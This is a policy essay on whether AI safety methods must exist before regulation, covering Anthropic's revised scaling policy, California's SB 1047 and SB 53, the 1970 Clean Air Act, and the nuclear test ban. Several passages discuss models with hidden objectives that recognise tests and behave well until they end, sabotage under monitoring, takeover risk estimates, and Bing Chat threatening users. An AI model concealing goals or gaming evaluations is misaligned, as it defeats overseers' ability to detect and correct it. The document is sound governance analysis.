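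Its second reason is that the science of evaluating models is immature. The old policy depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold, which Anthropic found much harder to determine than it had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

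Anthropic introduced safeguards in these uncertain cases as a precaution. But it had also hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a threshold, and its uncertainty weakened its argument. The uncertainty is also a problem for the preparation view, because outsiders can't enforce a threshold if the developer can't tell whether a model has passed it.

Anthropic also blames an anti-regulatory political climate, and says it might not be able to meet the policy's higher levels alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that its highest security level was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

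Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. He thought the old commitments pressured people inside Anthropic to understate what its models could do, because an honest finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to introduce very costly safeguards or even pause.

In place of the promise, Anthropic will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, nonbinding goals. Every three to six months, it will also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

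The rewrite came out during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who said the timing was unrelated. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July 2026.

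### How critics read the rewrite

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms, because if a competitor is willing to release something dangerous, Anthropic doesn't make the world much worse by releasing its own version. But he saw the rewrite as an admission that voluntary commitments don't work. He also objected to Anthropic saying it "cannot" commit to certain measures alone, and thought "will not" would be more accurate.

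Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Hashim that the company had hoped its original promises might lead to a treaty or legislation, but that neither had happened. He thought Anthropic would lose its credibility on AI risk if it stopped training frontier models while others continued.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also still largely assesses its own work. But Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They add that if competition is the core problem, Anthropic's own logic requires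 it to push harder for regulation.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put more weight on the lack of methods. He told TIME, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that the change showed Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

Critics of the direct-use view can point out that Anthropic, which presented itself as unusually committed to safety, gave up its most demanding promise before it had to keep it. But the company kept its classifiers and other existing safeguards, which did not put it at a serious disadvantage, and stopped promising measures that would have. This is only one company, but it suggests that developers will voluntarily use a safety method that burdens them little and may need a law before they adopt one that burdens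 them heavily.

Critch's and Christiano's models both assume that a company decides for itself when its product is ready, but Anthropic's argument implies that competitors partly decide this. Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor's plans force the company to launch in month 10 with or without the method. Reliability on that date is 80 without the method and 90 with it, so users get the full 10-point improvement. Intense competition makes it harder for a company to keep a promise to wait, but it also increases the direct value of a method that the company can use without waiting.

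### Whether the two views exclude each other

A method can reduce risk when a developer uses it today and also make a future law possible. The two views differ only on which benefit is the main one.

Shah argued in his comment on Critch's post that even the fields Critch scored lowest would help with governance demands. He expected most demands to be for AI systems to have some property, such as fairness, that people can describe only vaguely. Developers would have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in unfamiliar situations. Research close to preference learning helps with the training, and robustness research helps with the unfamiliar situations. Shah expected this approach to meet some demands within a decade, such as the demand that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

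Nisan made a similar point about legitimacy, arguing that better alignment techniques would make it easier to demand that companies not sell products that do things no one wants.

Anthropic's policy shows how voluntary use can lead to law. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This resembles Critch's account of how one company can legitimise a demand, except that Anthropic adopted a practice rather than publishing research in advance. It is less clear that the classifiers have had this effect, because the state laws require companies to publish a framework but largely let them choose their own safeguards.

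Anthropic does not expect voluntary use to be enough either. It writes in the new policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

The views lead to different advice for a researcher choosing a project. Someone who improves a classifier's accuracy can expect developers to use the result soon, and on the direct-use view that is reason enough to do it. By contrast, much of the value of research on making security against foreign governments cheaper may depend on a later law, because Anthropic has said it won't promise such security unilaterally. Critch and Christiano would probably disagree most about a method that makes AI agents more reliable at ordinary work, because they differ on how much of the improvement would reach the public.

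## The argument that rules should come first and force the methods

On the rules-first view, a legislature that waits for safety methods before it passes a law gives AI companies a veto. The companies have most of the models, computing power and staff that the research needs, and a company that expects a law to be expensive benefits if the methods never appear. Even without bad faith, a research director who has money for only five of ten projects may choose not to fund a test that could delay next year's product.

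In 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. The carmakers settled, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1973 ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Federal law at the time required officials to set emission limits in line with existing technology, so the carmakers stood to gain if better controls did not exist.

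If the law bars a developer from selling a model until it passes a test, the test becomes very valuable to the developer, and outside firms can make money by inventing it. Customers may never create that market on their own. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported regulation in 1970 because he thought individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

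If nobody invents the test, the developer can't sell the model. Supporters of the rules-first view consider this the right outcome, because a company that wants to release a potentially dangerous product should bear the burden of not knowing whether it is safe.

### Waiting for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar argument about evidence of danger. It responds to people who want policymakers to wait for more evidence before acting. One was Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani also wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

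Casper and colleagues reply that companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If a legislature waits for this evidence before regulating, companies may never write it down.

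Some dangers also leave little evidence before the first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. They add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

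Casper and colleagues think only some rules should come first. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing understanding.

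They list 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real, including model registration, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent third-party risk assessments. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 fully required the third-party assessments. The yearly audit in Illinois will only partly implement that measure.

The argument is strong for duties to document and disclose, which developers can mostly perform with existing methods. It is much weaker for a rule that forbids the release of a model until its developer has shown that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues and conceals. Casper and colleagues' concession about substantive rules applies to that rule. Their opponents, Bommasani's group, asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and supported incident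 reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues complain that the group did not specify what regulators should do about incident reporting or the registry.

### Going without the product

Some supporters of the rules-first view expect the methods to follow once a demanding law passes. They favour technology-forcing rules, in which legislatures set requirements that existing technology cannot meet to bring about technology that can. Others would accept a long or permanent halt.

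Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that governments should not permit developers to build long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. They also want governments to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, because people might interfere with its plans. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, which could, for instance, recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

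This proposal doesn't require measuring what an agent intends, which nobody knows how to do. An inspector may be able to count the chips in a data centre instead. But someone still has to decide which agents qualify as "sufficiently capable", using either a capability evaluation or a rough substitute, such as the amount of computing used in training.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories want the prohibition to last until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter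 #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right.

The first of these conditions would give companies that wanted to build superintelligence a reason to fund safety research, so the prohibition might work as a technology-forcing rule without a deadline. But no research result could guarantee public support, and scientists might never reach a consensus. People who sign the statement therefore have to be willing to go without superintelligence indefinitely, whereas supporters of technology forcing are counting on a short wait.

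### The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970

The best-known bet that rules would force new methods concerned car exhaust. By 1970 the United States had regulated emissions for several years with disappointing results. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare had told Congress in 1967 that emissions control technology tended to "meander along" until regulation pulled it forward.

On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts that carmakers did not know how to make. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from 1971 levels by 1976. The law gave carmakers what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if, among other conditions, a company had tried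 in good faith to meet them and shown that effective technology was not available.

Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, said the amendments could do "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). In the spring of 1972, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, Volvo and the truck maker International Harvester asked for the suspension.

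The EPA had to find out what was possible, but the settlement of the 1969 case had forbidden the carmakers to share research on emission controls. This left what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an information vacuum. The EPA held hearings, subpoenaed suppliers and other car manufacturers, and ended up with data on 500 test vehicles. It got the data only because the law obliged it to make a decision, which supports Casper and colleagues' claim that regulation can produce evidence.

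Only one car had met the limits, and nobody had driven any of the cars the 50,000 miles over which the limits applied. In an independent study requested by Congress, the National Academy of Sciences found that the necessary technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions.

William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused the suspension anyway. His staff had predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". They used an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. The choice of factor could decide whether a car met the standard. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, which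 is within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's would give 0.75, which is over it.

The carmakers went to court. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the EPA could count on technology still under development, but found the agency's prediction too poorly supported to outweigh the tests. The court also reasoned that an unnecessary suspension would do little environmental harm, because the limits for 1974 cars were already far below the emissions of uncontrolled cars, while the economic damage could be grave if the EPA refused a suspension and the technology then failed. It sent the decision back to the agency.

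On 11 April 1973, Ruckelshaus issued the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand*, which gave the industry its extra year but set demanding interim limits, and stricter ones in California that would require a catalytic converter on every new car. The converter passes exhaust over a catalyst that turns most of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into less harmful gases. Time magazine reported that carmakers expected converters to fail long before 50,000 miles and warned of supply problems and even plant closures if they had to fit them to every car in a single year.

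Almost all carmakers nonetheless installed catalysts in 1975, according to a report for the California Air Resources Board. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record says the 1975 models achieved 83% of the final goal.

The rest took much longer. After further postponements, Congress moved the deadlines again in 1977 and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit, which Ruckelshaus had already called unreasonably strict in light of new medical evidence.

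| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Interim limit for 1975 outside California | Model year and limit after 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980, unchanged |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981, unchanged |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.0 (not part of the suspension) | 1981, loosened to 1.0 |

### How much the law contributed

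The timing suggests that the law brought converters into use years earlier than the market would have. Suppliers responded as the rules-first view predicts. Specialty chemical and electronics firms entered the market for emission controls, and carmakers worked with outside companies such as Engelhard and Corning. The cuts were expensive. Lee and colleagues cite an EPA estimate of $746 per vehicle for a 90% reduction from pre-1970 levels.

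Lee and colleagues tested the effect on invention by counting 2,108 patents for car emission controls between 1968 and 1998. After they allowed for the general trend in car patents, patenting was higher in the 1970s and 1990s, when new limits were coming, than in the 1980s, when regulatory pressure had eased. But their direct measure of that pressure, the cost of compliance, was not significantly related to emission patents. They think the low pressure of the 1980s masked the effect. They may be right, but a comparison of decades can't rule out other causes, so the patent counts are weaker evidence than the appearance of converters on the 1975 models.

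Another technology-forcing rule from about the same time required the same carmakers to install automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, for front seats by July 1973. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then gave up. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) point out that airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They argue that politics and the regulatory process, rather than cost or complexity, explain why the two rules had different results. They had noted in earlier work that the safety agency could delay its own standards, whereas the EPA depended on Congress. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box" and that a first working system is a long way from one that suppliers and carmakers can put in every car.

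### Would forcing work for hidden objectives?

Congress could specify clean exhaust in grams per mile and the EPA could prescribe a procedure for measuring it, but the agency and the carmakers still fought over how to predict emissions at 50,000 miles. There is no such unit for the requirement "show that the model has no hidden objective." A developer would have to prove an absence, and a model that passes every test may have no hidden objective or may be good at hiding one. A legislature could instead set a countable target, for example by requiring developers to find nine out of ten hidden objectives that outsiders had planted in copies of a model. But developers might learn to find planted objectives without getting any better at finding ones that arise by accident in training.

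Congress also had a candidate technology, whether or not its members knew much about it. The engineer Eugene Houdry invented a catalytic converter well before 1970. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, the lead in petrol coated the catalyst and stopped it working, so Houdry turned to forklifts and industrial chimneys. The obstacle was known, and the government could remove it. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how the EPA did this by requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters.

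Interpretability is probably the nearest candidate for detecting hidden objectives. Anthropic's researchers could find the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a model, but finding one pattern does not show that a model lacks another that nobody has thought to look for. No one can yet name a single obstacle, like lead in petrol, whose removal would make the method work.

This part of the history also supports the preparation view. The 1970 law demanded more than carmakers could then achieve, but they could start from the converter Houdry had already invented. Without it, five years might have been far too short.

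A forcing rule also needs a credible penalty. The Clean Air Act let the EPA stop the sale of cars that failed emissions standards, but the D.C. Circuit thought this power would "undoubtedly never be exercised" against the whole industry, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. An AI regulator might find it easier to block a single new model, since customers could keep using the old ones. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model or fine the developer in proportion to its turnover. Illinois's law caps fines at $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company subject to its main duties. A fine of that size would hardly persuade a company to start an expensive research programme.

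Finally, the EPA could postpone the full requirement and still get some of the benefit by setting an interim limit, since a car that emits half as much carbon monoxide is worth having. California served as a large trial, and Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that converters would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure. Unlike a partial cut in emissions, a partial proof that a model has no hidden objective may be worth very little. An AI regulator would need a different kind of interim standard, perhaps one that allows developers to use an untested model only under close monitoring and for work where sabotage would do limited harm.

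Current frontier AI laws do little to force developers to create better methods, since a developer can comply by using the best existing tests even if those tests would miss a hidden objective. The laws resemble American emission rules before 1970, which were based on technology that companies already had.

### Whether an unmeetable rule survives

Critics of the rules-first view object that if nobody can meet a rule, the legislature will repeal it or officials will ignore it. Companies know this and may spend their money on lobbying instead of research. Environmentalists feared that when Ruckelshaus granted the carmakers their extra year.

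Relaxing a rule late can also put the company that worked hardest to meet it at a disadvantage. The D.C. Circuit noted that Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and that the cleaner cars of the time performed worse. If Ford had prepared to build cleaner cars and the government had then relaxed the limits to suit General Motors, Ford would have been worse off for obeying the law. An AI developer that spent a year learning to detect hidden objectives would face the same risk. Each company therefore has a reason to let another go first, which weakens the pressure the rule was supposed to create.

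The reply is that a rule can still work if its deadline is postponed. The Clean Air Act's deadlines slipped by five or six years, but the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits survived, and interim limits produced most of the cuts early. The D.C. Circuit thought that a limited safety valve made a strict rule easier to keep. For AI, a legislature could announce in advance that if no method appeared by the deadline, companies would face interim restrictions rather than be free to release their systems.

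This reply depends on having a worthwhile interim standard, and the demand about hidden objectives has none. It works better for demands that developers can partly meet, such as a limit on how often a model gives useful help with a biological weapon.

Supporters of a halt can answer that a developer can obey a ban on superintelligence by not building it and still sell its existing models, whereas a carmaker in 1975 could not stop making cars without ruining itself. No one can call obeying such a ban technically impossible. The pressure for repeal would come from the fear that a rival company or country was building superintelligence anyway, much as Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. To address that fear, governments would need ways to check what others were training, and these are among the methods that Shih and colleagues are trying to prepare.

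## Whether missing methods or missing political will hold regulation back

In a reply to Critch's post, Koen Holtman, who used to work for a maker of medical equipment, said that governments could oversee AI companies without any new science. A company that wants to sell a medical device, including one that uses AI to diagnose patients, has to document every step of its development and quality assurance. The regulator can audit these records and keep the device off the market if the company's processes aren't good enough. Holtman thought governments could demand the same of companies that build powerful AI for the public.

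Holtman liked Critch's principle that some demands have to wait for technical progress, and had used it to choose his own research. But he did not believe that missing methods were a significant obstacle to overseeing AI companies. He thought a politician who wanted stricter oversight could propose it at once, so he ranked interpretability and accountability research lower than Critch did. He ranked corrigibility, the study of how to build systems that let people correct them or switch them off, higher than Critch did because he saw no low-tech substitute for it.

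If Holtman is right, something other than missing methods must be holding regulation back. On the institutions-first view, it is a shortage of political will, legal powers and skilled staff.

### Evidence that political will is scarce

Segerie (2026) argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that an extra hour of work on AI safety now does more good in advocacy than in research. He runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he warns readers to discount his argument accordingly.

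Part of his evidence is that companies and governments don't use the methods they already have. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices found across the companies would score 59%, so Anthropic could gain 24 points by adopting what its competitors already do. No company earned the remaining 41 points, and the scores don't show how many of them depend on new science.

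DNA synthesis is a clearer example. Firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Advocates have asked for mandatory screening for years, and even the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but no government required it when Segerie wrote in mid-2026.

Segerie also reports that senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. He says AI governance organisations in the United States employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would prefer a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates to each researcher. By his count, 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed either loss of control over AI or AI that matches people in all areas.

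Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter had an AI model read them all and found that 108, about 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie agreed his search had been too narrow, but he found only about nine submissions that discussed the danger in terms of extinction or permanent human disempowerment.

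These numbers are good evidence that few officials think about catastrophic risk, but much weaker evidence that officials who did would have the methods they needed. Segerie tries to show how much political will could achieve by citing estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement, though he later raised the second figure to about 19%. These figures are one person's judgements. Part of the reduction comes from the time the agreement would give people to apply technical safety work, so even this estimate relies on research.

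Another commenter doubted that existing best practices would be enough. Segerie replied that the way to find out is to apply them, since incident reports and safety cases would show when current methods were starting to fail.

Segerie also wants some kinds of research to continue. In all his presentations to policymakers, he uses an experiment showing that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. This research increases political will by making the danger believable, whereas Critch expects research to work by showing that companies can meet a demand. Segerie comes closer to Critch when he asks for a shared library of safety filters that smaller developers could adopt cheaply, which he says is meant to make it easier for companies to agree.

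### Two kinds of feasibility

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues treat methods and institutions as separate requirements. They call a proposal technically feasible if experts agree on the engineering solutions it needs, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop and enforce it. They examine four common proposals and find technical and institutional obstacles to each.

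| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Officials need expertise to know what to ask for and to verify the answers |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Agencies face many models, evasion and overlapping responsibilities |
| Licensing | Regulators must set a standard without knowing how people will use the model | An agency must approve, monitor and revoke licences, and decide which updates need a new one |
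| Auditing | Experts don't agree on how to measure properties such as fairness | No agency is equipped to do the audits, and private auditors may not be independent |

"Technically infeasible" can mean that a method doesn't exist. Guha and colleagues give the example of reliably marking AI-written text so that others can identify it. Experts disagree about whether this is possible. The phrase can also mean that several methods exist and experts disagree about which to use, or that a working method forces regulators to sacrifice something else they want, such as accuracy, and neither of these problems requires inventing a new method.

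New York City required employers to audit their hiring software for bias before it had specified what the audits should measure. The city planned to start enforcing the law in January 2023 but postponed enforcement twice, after many people asked what the audits should involve. In April it published a final rule that specified the measurements, including a ratio that compares outcomes for people of different sexes and races. Anyone with the data could already have calculated this ratio, but officials had to choose it, which took months.

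Fingerprinting took far longer. American government scientists began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard for describing fingerprint ridges followed in 1986. After the attacks of September 2001, policymakers badly wanted better identity checks at the border. Even with more than three decades of research to draw on, the United States did not collect all ten fingerprints at every visa office and airport until 2008. Guha and colleagues think AI standards may require a similar investment.

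In financial auditing, the institution came before standardised accounting. Accountants were auditing companies by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the United States standardised financial accounting only after the crash of 1929, when regulators made audits compulsory for public companies.

A valid method can also fail because an institution isn't ready to use it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists non-technical obstacles to regulation, including courts and agencies whose rules of evidence are poorly suited to complex, probabilistic proofs. For example, a developer might show that a model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of some failure, but a judge might have no settled way to decide whether that is good enough.

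Guha and colleagues show that even a legislature with plenty of political will would need methods and staff for the more ambitious proposals. A duty to report harmful incidents is one exception, and they recommend it partly because it requires little technical or institutional capacity. They deliberately leave out whether Congress would pass a proposal, so their analysis can't show whether political will is scarcer than methods.

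### What a paper trail proves

Supporters of the preparation view can accept everything Holtman wrote about medical devices and still object that a paper trail shows only that a company followed a process. Suppose a developer promises to run 200 tests of whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. It runs all 200, the model gives no useful help in any of them, and the company keeps perfect records. If the testers were bad at drawing out the model's full abilities, the records will look the same as they would for a harmless model.

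A medical regulator can usually check paperwork against a measurement. The maker of software that detects lung cancer can run it on scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and count the cancers it misses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first AI device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Guha and colleagues warn that the FDA's approach may not suit the most capable general models. Approval tests work best when they resemble the way people will use a product, as crash tests resemble common crashes. But nobody knows all the uses of a general model when its developer releases it.

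Holtman's proposal would still do some good. Inspectors could catch a company that skipped its tests or ignored their results, and employees might take more care if they knew a regulator would read their reports. But the regulator's strongest power, blocking a release, depends on judging whether the company's processes are good enough. Without a valid test, the regulator would have to defer to the company or block products on suspicion, and some supporters of the rules-first view would be happy with blocking.

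Holtman is right that oversight can begin without new methods, but the preparation view is also right that such oversight can't establish that a model is safe. Whether this limit matters to legislators depends on whether they avoid demands that look unachievable, as Critch assumes. California's attempts to regulate frontier AI are one test of that assumption.

### How SB 1047 failed

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that they would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent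 threats to public safety.

The bill originally created a Frontier Model Division, a government body to oversee the developers. Legislators removed it before the bill reached the governor, after pressure from the technology industry, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) calls the bill's requirements "premature", but also argues that they would duplicate federal efforts and hold back American technology. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued mainly that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the country needed a federal framework instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision and had acknowledged that companies could implement the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California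 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. If Wiener read OpenAI's letter fairly, one of the bill's most important opponents did not claim that its requirements were impossible to meet.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it selected models by size and cost. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He also warned that a law limited to large models could give the public a false sense of security.

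Newsom's technical objection was that California should not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he had asked researchers, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help produce one. But in the same message he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

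Newsom's complaint about size is partly technical. Legislators use training cost as a stand-in for danger because they have no agreed test of danger. With good enough capability evaluations, a law could cover any model above a certain level of dangerous ability, however little it cost to train. On this reading, a missing method helped defeat SB 1047.

However, in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. He had given this feature as a reason for his 2024 veto, but it probably did not decide the veto on its own, since he later accepted it.

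### What survived in SB 53

If technical difficulty had determined the outcome, SB 53 should have kept the parts of SB 1047 that companies could already carry out and dropped the rest.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Does it need a new safety method? | Result in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | No | Kept, as a published framework |
| Report safety incidents | Not for incidents that people notice | Kept |
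| Protect employees who report dangers | No | Kept |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance | Not for checking that the company followed its protocol | Dropped |
| Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | Mostly not for current models | Dropped |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, to judge the risk reliably | Dropped |

Companies could perform all the surviving duties with existing methods, as Critch's premise predicts. But two of the dropped duties were also largely feasible. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, as Illinois will require from 2028, and a developer can generally turn off a model that runs on its own computers. Interference with a company's business explains the list better than technical difficulty does, because SB 53 kept the duties that interfere least.

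California responded to immature science by passing a less demanding law, SB 53, rather than postponing legislation until the science improved. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach that Newsom's experts recommended. In their report on the law, Singer and colleagues write that policymakers face a dilemma because they may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later laws.

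OpenAI's position also changed without any obvious technical breakthrough. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, in September 2026 the company endorsed the part of the federal FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits of the largest developers, the first time it had supported such a federal mandate. This fits the preference for federal rules it expressed in 2024. The endorsement also followed a summer of serious AI incidents, which probably changed the politics more than any paper about auditing had.

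If someone had published a perfect test for catastrophic risk in September 2024, it would have met Newsom's request for empirical analysis and allowed Wiener to replace the cost threshold. OpenAI would still have wanted a federal law, and the Chamber would still have worried about American competitiveness. The technical objection seems to have given the governor a respectable reason to act on these motives, more than it decided the outcome. But one veto can't settle whether missing methods or missing political will generally holds regulation back, and SB 1047 required little that was clearly impossible.

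### The nuclear test ban

William_S, a commenter on Critch's post, asked for fuller examples of demands that could not be met until research progressed. The ban on nuclear testing is one of the best historical examples, because governments had to decide whether to ban explosions they might not be able to detect.

By 1958, public pressure to stop nuclear tests was strong, largely because of radioactive fallout. That July and August, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be verified. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect, but underground explosions were harder because their vibrations resemble those of earthquakes. The scientists concluded that about 180 monitoring posts on land and at sea could detect and identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the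 sites of suspicious events.

The report had the kind of effect Critch hopes for. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. Talks began on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing while they negotiated.

But the experts had based their estimate for underground explosions largely on one American test, Rainier, in 1957. More American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected. An explosion of a given size therefore looked like a smaller earthquake, and earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each step down in magnitude. American officials now thought the network would struggle to identify explosions below about 20 kilotons. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which would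 muffle the signal perhaps 300-fold. When the United States tried this in a salt cavity in 1966, the reduction was closer to 70-fold.

Soviet negotiators resented the revision and suspected that the Americans wanted inspections so they could spy. The revision also gave American opponents of a ban a technical argument against it. Critch fears similar damage from exaggerated claims, although the Geneva experts seem to have been mistaken rather than dishonest.

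By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States was asking for seven. Better seismology would have left fewer suspicious events to inspect and so less to argue about. But no scientific finding showed that seven inspections would be adequate and three useless. The gap also reflected Soviet secrecy and President Kennedy's need to win over the Senate.

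The treaty that the three countries signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor with its own equipment. It left out underground tests, which they couldn't check, and the nuclear powers continued those for decades. The scope of the ban matched what governments could check, which is the clearest support for Critch's premise in either case.

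### When the methods arrived before the treaty

The United States started Project Vela in 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear tests. The project funded a lot of basic seismology, including a network of about 120 standardised stations around the world, whose records also helped geologists confirm the theory of plate tectonics.

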